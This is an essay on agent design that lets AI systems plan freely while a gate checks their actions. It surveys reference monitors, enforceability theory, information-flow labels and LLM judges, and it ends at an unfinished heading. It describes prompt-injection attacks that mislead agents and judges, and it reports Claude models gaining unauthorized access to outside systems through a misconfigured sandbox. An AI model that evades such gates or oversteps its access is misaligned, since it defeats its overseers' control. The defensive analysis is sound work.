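# Letting AI systems plan freely while controlling only what they execute, and where that breaks

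## The principle and the argument for it

An AI system that separates planning from execution is allowed to reason about and propose anything, but a separate check decides which proposals take effect. This design has become common for language-model agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop, give it information about a task and carry out the operations it requests. It is attractive because nobody has a good way to specify which thoughts a capable planner should have, whereas banks, companies and operating systems have long experience specifying who may do what. The design is simple, but it is less clear how much safety it provides and against which kinds of harm.

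### A purchasing agent and its gate

Suppose a company uses such an agent to cut its spending on supplies. The agent reads the company's mail, works out where the company is overpaying, and proposes payments to suppliers. The agent's language model produces only text. To make what engineers call a tool call, it writes text in a fixed format, such as the name of a payment function with a payee and an amount, and the surrounding software recognises the format and runs the function.

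The model usually produces a plan before it makes a tool call. A plan is a description of steps meant to bring about an outcome, whether or not anyone carries them out. Here the plan might be to move the packaging order to a cheaper supplier, pay the first invoice early for the discount and let the old contract lapse. Execution means carrying out a step so that something outside the planner changes, as when money leaves the company's account. The company installs a gate, which is a check by software or a person that a proposed action must pass before execution. This gate might allow payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on an approved list, hold larger ones for the finance manager and block everything else.

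*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces an action from request to goal, plan, tool call, and finally a concrete operation with the amount and recipient filled in. In its design, the gate judges that final operation because it can differ a good deal from the plan it came from.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design for a gate of this kind, gives the bluntest recent statement of the principle: authorization is "advisory to reasoning but mandatory for execution". A refusal gives the planner information but doesn't stop it from reasoning about the forbidden payment. The refusal binds only the software that moves the money.

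The agent emits a proposal *I*, and the system converts it to a standard record *A* = Canon(*I*), so that "pay Norpack its September invoice" and an equivalent tool call produce the same record. The conversion discards the agent's written justification. A fixed function, the gate, then takes the record, the company's policies *P* and the current state *S* (how much the agent has spent today, for example) and returns PERMIT, DEFER or DENY. The action executes if and only if the result is PERMIT. DEFER holds the action for a person to review. If the person approves it, the approval changes *S* and the gate evaluates the same record again. If the gate crashes or times out, nothing executes.

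Fatmi tested this on a single workstation. All ten thousand calls that bypassed the gate failed, because the tools rejected any call without a signed permit for that exact action. The median decision took about two milliseconds. A broader measure of coverage was 0.9993 rather than 1, which Fatmi attributes to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test set-up. Fatmi had instrumented these tools to require a permit, so the result covers only tools that enforce this check. The design assumes that every tool does so and that the gate sits on every path to the tools.

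Other designs from 2026 use the same division. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) treats model outputs as proposals to validate against system state and policy, and *Parallax* (2026) confines the reasoning part to a process that can only propose. In TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution*, the engineer Varun Raj described this division to business readers as a move from "decide and act" to "decide, validate and then act".

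### Two ancestors in computer security

The idea of a check that a program cannot get around is half a century old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Anderson's panel wanted to guard against a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell operating system of the time failed this standard badly. Its memory checks switched off whenever the supervisor program acted for a user, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many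 to analyse.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes complete mediation, the requirement to check every access to every object, among its design principles. For an AI agent, the condition becomes that no effect can occur without passing the gate, where an effect is any change outside the system caused by running it, including what others learn as a result. This is much more demanding than the original, because an administrator could list Anderson's objects, which were files, programs and devices, but nobody can list everything a purchasing agent might change by sending an email. Even for the original requirement, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement and hard to prove, and that focusing too narrowly on mechanisms that look logically unbeatable "may lead to false confidence in the system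 as a whole".

Engineers now apply the reference monitor to tool calls almost unchanged. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor intercepts a call, computes the state the call would produce, and either commits the change or discards it and returns an explanation to the agent.

The second ancestor, privilege separation, is closer to the principle because it divides a single program into a part that is allowed to fail and a part that must work correctly. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, rebuilt OpenSSH, a program for secure remote login. In the old version, a process with full control of the machine handled each connection, so one programming error could give an attacker that control. In the new version, an unprivileged process talks to the network and sends any request for a privileged operation to a small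 monitor, which validates it first. The unprivileged process can request a signature, for example, but never receives the signing key. About two thirds of the code ran without privilege, and the split would have contained several serious security holes, including some that nobody knew of at the time.

Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker might take over the unprivileged part completely, and people building gates for agents have inherited that assumption. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the OpenSSH monitor accepts only a short table of requests, some of them only once per connection, and a programmer can specify when each one is legitimate. A programmer can't settle in the same way whether the company should pay Norpack. Even in OpenSSH, an attacker who took over the unprivileged part could still open local network connections and use up the machine's resources.

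### The 2012 exchange over tool AI

The same division was central to a dispute in 2012, when no system could plan anything like a purchasing strategy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI more capable than people. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent.

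Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The software considers many routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program would lead it to deceive the driver. More generally, Karnofsky wrote, tools and agents both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P* given a fixed body of data *D*. An agent then executes *A*. A tool instead shows its user what *A* is, what it would probably lead to, and which alternatives also scored well. Wherever programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can build a tool instead of an agent. Tool AI is Karnofsky's term for an AI that computes and displays options and leaves acting to its user.

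Karnofsky was careful to distinguish this from an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The oracles in the institute's discussions were agents with goals, either shut in a box against their will, so to speak, or carefully built to have answering as their goal. A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no goals to contain. To the worry that a planner would need to go out and gather data, which is itself a kind of acting, the reply was that *D* stays fixed. If more data would help, the tool can report what it recommends collecting and why. (The purchasing agent would report that a quote from a third supplier was worth having, and stop there.)

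Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). His general complaint was that the proposal sounded safe only while it was stated in ordinary language; he dismissed "just make suggestions" as "just more English". Google Maps does not examine every route, and a general planner could not examine every action, so its plan depends on the search method as well as the goal. Yudkowsky counted four components that Karnofsky had left unexplained: one to grasp what the user wants, one to predict consequences, one to search for plans, and one to explain the winning plan to a person.

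Yudkowsky's most concrete worry was about how the system would explain its plans. A system might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer. The user asks why, but no human can verify that the protein folds as predicted, so the user approves on faith. Requiring plans to be understandable creates another problem, because the system then chooses explanations partly by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally asks before acting. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because human advice is usually not worth the trouble of getting it. He admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what is gained by having a plan go through a person.

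Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate planning from execution, and a gate like Faramesh depends on that separation. Yudkowsky was right that people would not stop at suggestions, because the purchasing agent exists to make payments, and a version that only displayed options would lose to one that paid the invoices. Engineers have since dropped the assumption Karnofsky relied on most, that the planner has no reason to mislead anyone. That assumption is fair for a route finder whose programmers wrote its scoring rule, but poor for a language model that has just read a supplier's mail, so Fatmi counts all of the agent's reasoning as untrusted. Because the modern principle assumes less about the planner than Karnofsky did, it has to assume more about the gate.

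### Why leave the reasoning free

The best reason not to restrict an AI system's reasoning as well as its actions is that its value comes from open-ended search. The purchasing agent is useful because it notices things nobody told it to look for, such as two suppliers reselling the same film, or a renewal clause that lapses in March. A designer who limited it to a list of permitted ideas would have to think of the good ones in advance. Yudkowsky's reply contains an example of this, although he used it for another purpose. Finding a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves took some thirty years of mathematics and computing, and people did it by inventing new algorithms, which no fixed procedure for thinking about cubes would have supplied. A planner also has to consider bad actions to reject them. An agent that could not think about what happens when the company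 stops paying a supplier would judge contracts poorly.

Actions, by contrast, are few and have a definite shape. A payment has a payee, an amount, an account and a date. Fatmi's standard record for any action at all has seven fields, and OpenSSH needed privilege for only a handful of operations. Reasoning has no comparable schema, and attempts to govern it from inside tend to be soft. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a rule in the prompt cannot serve as a gate, because it reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it should control, and the data can override it however carefully someone words the rule. If the company writes "never pay more than $5,000" into the agent's instructions, a forged email with contrary instructions competes with that sentence on roughly equal terms. A limit in the payment system has no such competitor. (Developers also have a reason connected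 with training for not penalising a model's written reasoning: the penalty can remove the evidence and leave the behaviour.)

The design is attractive mainly because the gate does not have to trust the planner. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's explanation of its action as an untrusted claim. If the purchasing agent states that a payment settles invoice 4471 from an approved supplier, the gate looks up the invoice. A persuasive explanation therefore does not help the agent, as long as the records are sound and the agent cannot alter them. If a guarantee holds whatever the planner does, it also holds for a more capable planner. Methods that depend on the planner's good character cannot guarantee this.

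### The argument in numbered form

Stripped down, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A plan harms no one until somebody acts on it.
2. Everything the system does to the world passes the gate.
3. The gate can tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

So the designer may leave reasoning unrestricted.

The argument has a gap, because premise 1 concerns somebody acting and premise 2 concerns only what the system does. If the finance manager reads the agent's plan and carries it out by telephone, a person has acted without any tool call reaching the gate. Counting the display of the plan as an effect can close the gap, and the definition above already does this by including what others learn. But the gate then has to judge documents as well as payments, and the point about actions having a definite shape no longer helps much.

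The claim that a plan harms no one until somebody acts on it would be weakened by any case where damage occurs without an executed step. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) states the underlying assumption that the agent has a reasoning space in which it can plan, reflect and verify candidate actions without altering anything outside. A planner that had to write to three suppliers before it could compare their prices would not satisfy that assumption. Nor would a plan whose text revealed the company's negotiating position to someone who read it but never carried out any of its steps. A harder case is a plan so dangerous that producing it is already most of the harm, because someone is bound to use it.

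Premise 2 fails if even one path from agent to system bypasses the gate. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate inside an operating system for agents. Its developer first announced that all 123 paths went through the gate, but withdrew the claim after a recount on the running system found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. Complete mediation still held for two classes of tool and system function, which is useful but less than premise 2 requires. A gate can also miss paths because of where it is placed. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the level of tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. The purchasing agent might declare that it is running a script to tidy a price list, and the script might send the list to a server abroad. Wu and colleagues say that their own design does not establish complete mediation, which depends on how the gate is installed.

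The claim that the gate can separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones fails if two actions match in every field the gate can examine but only one is acceptable. Such pairs occur in ordinary business. A payment of $4,200 to a supplier's new bank account is routine if the supplier has changed banks, but a theft if a fraudster wrote the letter announcing the change. *Kairos* concludes that authorization often depends on where a request came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intent, which it cannot specify in advance, so a gate limited to yes and no must err towards refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. Raj describes a related problem in systems where each step looks correct in isolation but the whole sequence drifts away from what the organisation wanted. A cumulative spending limit, which Fatmi's design allows, catches the simplest cases. A run of small, permitted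 orders that left the company dependent on a single supplier would still get through unless somebody had written a rule against it.

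## What a check on actions can and cannot enforce

Premise 3 is that the gate can distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Part of this can be settled mathematically. Well before language-model agents existed, computer scientists worked out which rules one ordinary program can enforce on another if it can observe each action just before it happens and step in.

### The monitor's cycle

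*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives a simple formal model of the cycle of intercepting and checking a tool call. The monitor keeps a state *s* that records whatever the rules depend on, such as balances, approvals and files already read. For a proposed call *t*, it computes *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ is a written description of what each tool does. A policy then maps *s′* to Allow or Block. The tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state only if the policy returns Allow.

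A gate can enforce a limit only if its state includes the information needed to check it. Suppose the company gives its purchasing agent a total of $1,000 for sundries and forbids any single payment above $500. The agent proposes three payments of $400. A gate that examines each payment alone allows all three because each is under $500, and the company spends $1,200. This gate applies its rule correctly but has nowhere to store the running total. A gate whose state includes that total blocks the third payment because it would bring spending to $1,200. The total also has to cover all suppliers. If the company kept a separate total for each one, three payments to three suppliers would still pass.

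Δ, the predicted effect of an action, also has to be right. Predicting the effect of a payment is simple arithmetic, but predicting the effect of an email is much harder. The policy can only block what appears in the predicted state, *s′*.

### What halting can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out what a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps one at a time and can only stop the program. The answer uses the idea of a safety property, a rule whose every violation occurs at a definite point in a single run and cannot be repaired afterwards. More exactly, a set *P* of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run *x* outside *P*, there is some number *n* such that no run beginning with the first *n* steps of *x* belongs to *P*. The $1,000 cap is a safety property because once the third payment breaks it, nothing the agent does afterwards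 changes the fact that spending went over.

Schneider proved that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has information only about the steps the program has taken so far, not about what it would do next. To stop a bad run, it must act after finitely many steps, and those steps alone must justify stopping. Only a safety property guarantees that every bad run reaches such a point.

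A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the agent eventually pays every valid invoice." However long an invoice has gone unpaid, the agent might still pay it tomorrow, so there is never a moment when it has definitely broken the rule. Schneider gives the example of a seller who takes a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else before serving the customer, but it cannot make the seller serve the customer.

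A deadline turns the invoice rule into a safety property, because after thirty days it is certain whether the invoice was paid on time. A halting monitor still cannot enforce the rule, because stopping the program does not stop time from passing. Schneider used a rule of this kind to show that the converse of his theorem is false. Halting the purchasing agent on day 29 only ensures that the invoice stays unpaid. A gate that blocks actions therefore cannot prevent harm by omission, and a company worried that its agent will let the fire insurance lapse needs some other mechanism to pay the premium.

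Several monitors running together enforce all of their rules, so the company can write its policy one rule at a time. When a monitor cannot enforce a rule, it can enforce a stricter one instead, but this stops some acceptable runs. Designers of gates for agents often make this trade-off.

### Holding actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can change a program's sequence of actions as well as halt it. An automaton here is an abstract machine that reads one action at a time and updates its state. An edit automaton can suppress an action while the program continues, and can insert actions of its own. The paper requires a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could trivially enforce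 almost any rule by suppressing every action.

One of their examples is the San Francisco cable car, where a passenger must show a ticket either before or after boarding. A halting monitor cannot determine whether to stop someone who boards without having shown one, because the passenger may still show it later. A monitor that can insert actions adds "show the ticket to the driver" before the boarding. If the passenger shows it again later, that does no harm.

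Suppression helps enforce rules about what must follow an action. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of gates for tool-using agents, Ray (2026) considers the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. This is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation may still arrive later. An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding each payment in a buffer until its confirmation comes. A gate that must decide on the payment immediately cannot enforce it, because the confirmation may never come if the gate allows the payment, and blocking the payment may stop a run that would have followed the rule. The purchasing company could use a buffer to hold payments until the warehouse reports a delivery. That works with suppliers who ship first, but a supplier who wants payment in advance would never ship.

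Ligatti and his co-authors also proved a limit on what suppressing and inserting actions can achieve. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, and the monitor must release each valid action before the program moves to the next, then these abilities add nothing, and the monitor can again enforce only safety properties. They noted that this strict requirement is often the right one for interactive programs, which need a returned value before they can continue. Language-model agents mostly work this way. The purchasing agent, for example, asks for a quote and reads the answer before deciding. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, repeat an email example from Ligatti's later work. A monitor cannot hold back a message until it sees what the program does with the reply, because the reply won't come until the message is sent. Holding actions back therefore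 helps only when the agent can continue without the result, as with a payment that can wait a week.

### Secrets, and runs that never happened

Some rules concern how different runs compare, rather than any single run. Noninterference, for example, requires that changing the secret data would not change what an outsider observes. Suppose the secret is the most the company would pay for a roll of packaging film, and the outsider is the supplier Norpack, which sees only the agent's offer. An agent that bases its offer on a published price list satisfies the rule. An agent that offers four fifths of the secret maximum violates it, because its offer changes with the secret.

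| | Secret maximum | Offer based on the price list | Offer based on the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| Run 2 | $15 | $8 | $12 |

The second version leaks, because Norpack can work back from the offer to the maximum. But a monitor that watches run 1 records an offer of $8 from either version. No amount of care in reading that log will separate them, since the difference lies in what the agent would have offered if the secret had been $15. (The monitor might inspect the agent's reasoning, but then it is no longer a check on actions.)

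For this reason, Schneider concluded that no execution monitor enforces exactly the absence of information flow. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) studied more elaborate mechanisms for enforcing hyperproperties, which are rules that relate several runs to each other, as noninterference does. If a known number of copies of the system run side by side, an enforcer can compare their outputs and correct them, and Coenen and her co-authors built a prototype that does so. If the runs come one after another without a fixed limit, as they would with a company's purchasing agent, enforcement is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm handles every such rule. They also point out that halting can reveal information. If the gate blocks every offer above a confidential ceiling, a supplier who notices that an expected offer never arrived has learned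 something about the ceiling.

The company can instead use a stricter rule that can be checked from a single run. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file. This ban would keep the maximum price secret if it covered every way of sending a message, but the agent could not negotiate after looking up its budget.

### What labels achieve instead

Information-flow labels are a compromise between that ban and no protection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent planner built at Microsoft that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If the agent combines a document that Ana and Ben may read with one that Ben and Cho may read, only Ben may read the result. The integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and anything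 derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. Before a tool call, FIDES can check that the decision to make the call did not depend on untrusted data and that everyone who will receive the information is allowed to read it.

With labels, the monitor's check needs only the history of the current run, not a comparison with runs that never happened. The resulting guarantee, which Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, is weaker than noninterference. It covers the direct copying of data but not what an observer infers from the agent's choice of actions. If the purchasing agent emails a second supplier only when the budget exceeds $50,000, the email can contain no secret data and still reveal that the budget is above that amount. Costa and colleagues considered enforcing noninterference but rejected it as too restrictive. In practice it would forbid almost any outward action after the agent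 had read something confidential.

Labels also spread, so once the agent has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict policy would stop it from paying anyone. FIDES limits this by storing untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass from tool to tool without reading. When the planner needs information from the contents, it asks a second model, which has no tools, a narrow question. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a policy may let the agent act on it where it would not let the agent act on free text.

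Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. It also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1. With the policy checks switched off, the mechanism for hiding data lowered performance by 6.3%, and attacks succeeded.

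CaMeL, another system from 2025, takes this approach further. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes the plan using only the user's request, and a second model without tools processes untrusted data. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the plan is a Python program, and the loss of usefulness should shrink as models become better at writing them.

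CaMeL limits free planning. Its planner may consider anything, but it has to fix the structure of the plan before the system reads any outside data. A purchasing agent built this way could pay a stack of invoices, but it would have trouble noticing an unexpected clause in a supplier's letter and changing course unless the program had provided for that clause. Costa and colleagues call tasks like the second one data dependent, because the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the agent reads. The difficulty seems to be general. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that plans written as graphs are easiest to check in advance and that records of steps are the most studied basis for run-time checks. Neither allows both a complete check before execution and arbitrary open-ended planning.

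Labels can also cover combinations of tools that are harmless separately. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, by Schneider (a different Schneider), Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), starts with one tool that reads internal files and another that sends data to outside servers. Each passes its own check, but together they can export a confidential document. The team's system applies the strictest policy of any tool in a session to the whole session. They tested it on a catalogue of 32 tools under 16 policies. The default mode rejected 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of triples, and a looser mode rejected 42.5% and 60.5%. These are shares of all possible combinations, many of which nobody would want to use, so they don't measure lost work, but they do suggest how quickly a cautious rule restricts an agent that needs several tools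 for one job.

AgentDojo tests whether outsiders can turn an agent against its user through the data it reads. It does not test what happens when an agent does damage by faithfully carrying out the user's own request. Labels don't help in that case, because all the data involved may be trusted.

### Rules that depend on meaning

So far, the monitor could evaluate its rules exactly. Ray's paper is about what changes when it can't. The example is an assistant with three rules: never email personal data to anyone off an approved list, never let a day's transfers to one recipient exceed a cap, and send nothing once the user has withdrawn access. A program can check the cap and the withdrawal without error. But deciding whether a message contains personal data requires interpreting what it means, which only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can do.

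For exact rules, Ray proves a version of Schneider's theorem suited to agents. A gate that decides before each irreversible action, and never interferes with a compliant run, can enforce exactly those safety properties whose acceptable beginnings it can recognise with its storage. The proof uses a run that breaks a rule even though each of its finite beginnings could have continued into a compliant run. The gate must allow each action because the run could still turn out to be compliant, so it ends up allowing the whole run.

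Payees and amounts don't come from a fixed list, so the gate needs more storage as new ones appear. This causes little trouble while the agent is running, but it can make the rules hard to check beforehand, for instance to find out whether a set of rules ever forbids anything. Ray shows that a program can answer this question for caps and quotas whose counters only go up. No program can answer it in every case if the rules can use two counters that also go down, such as budgets that refunds replenish, and can test them for zero.

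A fallible judge misses some violations and blocks some legitimate actions. The information available to the judge determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks at each miss rate, and no cleverer rule or committee of judges using the same information can do better. Errors also accumulate over a run. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation and an agent attempts twenty, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

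Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The judges' ability to tell the two apart ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ray then set each judge's blocking threshold with a statistical method meant to keep the share of missed attacks below a chosen level. At a level of 5%, every judge had to block everything, largely because the sample was so small. With half of the 35 attackers' goals, which is 17 or 18 examples, the method's allowance for small samples already exceeds 5%. The result at 10% is more informative, because there a judge built on Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests.

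Untrusted content can mislead the judge as well as the planner. Ray added one short, fixed passage to the text that the judges read and left the request itself unchanged. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A threshold calibrated on ordinary data therefore offers no guarantee against an attacker unless someone has established how much an attacker can shift the scores.

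In another, more encouraging experiment, Ray paired identical tool calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one case and from untrusted data in the other. A judge given only the action can do no better than chance on such pairs. Given the context, a judge with 3 billion parameters ranked the unauthorized call as riskier in 56% of pairs, and one with 7 billion did so in 97%. *Kairos* had argued that authorization often depends on where a request came from, and Ray's result suggests that a gate given that information can use it well.

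Judges' scores also lose information when the monitor turns each one into a yes or no too early. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives an example with two messages that might contain protected information, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. Each falls below a threshold of 0.5, so the monitor allows it. But the chance that at least one contains protected information is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70%. The paper's method computes an upper limit on this chance that holds however the errors are related, and would block the action. The method assumes that attackers cannot alter the judges' error rates, which Ray's experiment with the added text gives reason to doubt.

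### The price in usefulness

Ray also ran a small agent through 949 episodes without a gate and with each of two gates. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of episodes and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. A strict gate reduced successful attacks to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and task success fell to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but the drop in successful attacks, to 3.2% of episodes, was not statistically significant.

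The gates also caused some attacks to succeed. In a paired comparison of 389 cases, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with it. The lighter gate prevented 29, and 22 succeeded only with it. Blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, and sometimes the new proposal is worse. Ray gives a two-step example in which two agents behave identically when nothing blocks them, but after a refusal one stops and the other proposes a new violation. Ray concludes that a company can't tell which kind of agent it has from recordings made without a gate, however many it collects.

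*Parallax* puts a series of checks between the planner and the tools, with fixed rules first, then trained classifiers and, for hard cases, a language model with a limited budget. It also saves the previous state before destructive operations, so the system can restore a deleted file but can't reverse a sent payment. In 280 adversarial test cases across nine categories, the default configuration blocked 98.9%, so about three got through, with no false positives. The strictest configuration blocked all of them. The test bypassed the planner and fed harmful tool calls straight to the checks. This is a fair test of whether the boundary holds when the planner is wholly compromised, but it doesn't measure how a planner reacts to a refusal or how much of its ordinary work it still finishes.

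When the rules are exact, a check can enforce them with much less loss of performance. Nguyen's *VerAct* separates a language model that proposes actions from a symbolic checker that verifies them against limits on medication doses, spending and the order of operations. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, the system succeeded in 80.1% and violated no constraint. A competing approach, in which a model writes the guard code, succeeded in 15.4%. Having the models verify their own actions lowered performance by 41%, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors, whereas a symbolic checker keeps running totals correctly.

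*Soteria* (2026) compares checking a plan with checking its execution on airline customer-service tasks. Unverified plans led to 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with a Gemini model. Verifying the plans in advance reduced these only to 10 and 24. The designers next broke the plans into simpler parts, and when they then added a run-time monitor, violations fell to zero with both models. Success rose to 60% and 62%, partly because a run that breaks a rule does not count as a success. This is good evidence for putting the check at the point of execution. But airline rules on refunds and baggage are about as explicit as rules can be, and it would be a mistake to expect the same result with rules about personal data or fair dealing.

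### Harm that no rule names

A result of zero violations means only that the system broke none of the listed rules. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe FORGE, a monitor that records which messages and documents may have influenced each action and checks a written policy against that history. It can block an outgoing email that depends on both a secret file and an untrusted document, while allowing the same email if it depends on neither. On AgentDojo, FORGE was as secure as information-flow control and completed substantially more tasks. But Palumbo and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes the policy faithfully expresses what the user intends, and that it does not cover unsafe actions the policy permits.

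Suppose the purchasing agent, still trying to cut costs, starts paying every small supplier on the last permitted day. Each payment goes to an approved supplier, stays under the limit and arrives on time, and the running total and labels are all correct. After some months, a small firm that made one essential part runs out of cash and closes, and the company's production line stops. The gate checked every action that led to this, and none of them broke its rules.

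Afterwards the company can add a rule about payment dates for small suppliers, and the gate will enforce it perfectly. But the company cannot write the general rule, "take no action that seriously damages the company", in a form that a program can check exactly. That rule depends on meaning, so it needs a fallible judge, with the misses and false blocks that Ray describes. A person approving payments would be fallible too. The judge would also have to foresee what a run of late payments leads to several months later, which is harder than recognising personal data. The company bought the planner because its own people were not good at that kind of foresight.

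## Where planning ends and acting begins

The argument's second premise is that everything the system does to the world passes through the gate. This assumes that a designer can tell which steps affect the world. A payment clearly does, but before proposing one, an agent looks things up, tries things out and writes things down, and designers usually count those steps as planning. If some of them change things outside the system, a gate that checks only payments and emails does not provide complete mediation.

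### Seven steps that are hard to place

One way to classify a step is to imagine that the system afterwards deletes everything the step produced. The step was planning if the outside world is then as it would have been without the step. It was execution if somebody has still learned something or some record has still changed, regardless of what the agent intended. The table applies this test to a purchasing agent considering whether the company should drop its supplier Norpack.

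| Step | What changes outside the planner | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning silently | Only the computing bill and the time used | Planning |
| Running code in a sandbox | Files that the system can delete | Planning, if the isolation holds |
| Searching the web | The search company receives the query | Execution, because it discloses something |
| Reading the company's own database | At most an entry in an access log | Planning, but the gate needs a record of it |
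| Filling in a web form to see what happens | Somebody else's records, once any data leaves | Execution from that moment |
| Saving a note to memory | What later runs of the agent will read | Planning with a delayed consequence |
| Briefing a second agent | What the second agent knows and may start doing | Execution, unless the same gate covers both agents |

Silent reasoning clearly counts as planning. Once the system deletes the agent's thoughts about doing without Norpack, only the bill and the lost time remain, and a spending limit can control both.

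A sandbox is an environment where code can run without reaching anything else. The agent might use one to simulate a year of orders from another supplier. This isolation depends on how the network is set up, and the agent may be wrong about that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet. The same commands would have been only part of a simulation if the environment had been sealed.

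Isolation can also work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in evaluations run inside the company's own sandbox software, reviewers found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. Models did take advantage of some configuration mistakes, but they compromised nothing beyond the sandbox. Anthropic has also added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and blocks the tool call before it runs.

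A web search sends the query to another company, even though it feels like reading. If the agent searches for 40 tonnes of film to replace Norpack's before March, the search company receives the outline of the plan, and deleting the agent's notes won't take it back. Opening a rival supplier's price page also leaves a record in that supplier's logs. The company running the agent may well decide that such disclosures are harmless, but that is still a decision about execution, which someone has to make.

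A read-only query to the company's own database increases what the agent could later give away, even though it changes no figures and tells outsiders nothing. For example, the agent could not put the highest price the company would pay in an email until it had run the query. The gate must therefore track what the agent has read, even if it never blocks a read. Information-flow labels work the same way. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) allows for this by letting the monitor register read-only observations whenever their values affect later permissions. If another company hosts the database, the query itself also discloses information to that company.

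A note saved to memory reaches nobody outside, and the system can delete it, but a later run of the agent may read it first. Suppose the agent summarises a supplier's letter and saves the sentence "Norpack's bank details have changed". A month later, a fresh run finds the sentence in its notes, with no sign that it came from a letter anyone could have forged. It is probably better to deal with this when the agent reads the note than when it writes it. Zhu and Wang assume that an attacker may control the agent's memory, so nothing stored there can authorize a step.

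Whether briefing a second agent counts as planning or acting depends on what that agent can do. If both agents run in one system and all their actions pass the same gate, the briefing only moves text from one part of the planner to another. If the second agent has its own accounts or belongs to another company, the briefing has already shared information and may have started work. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, point out that the second agent can carry on after the first has changed its plan. Limits on each agent may also fail to limit what the agents do together. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give the example of two agents that are each allowed one purchase and so can make two between them.

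### A form on a police website

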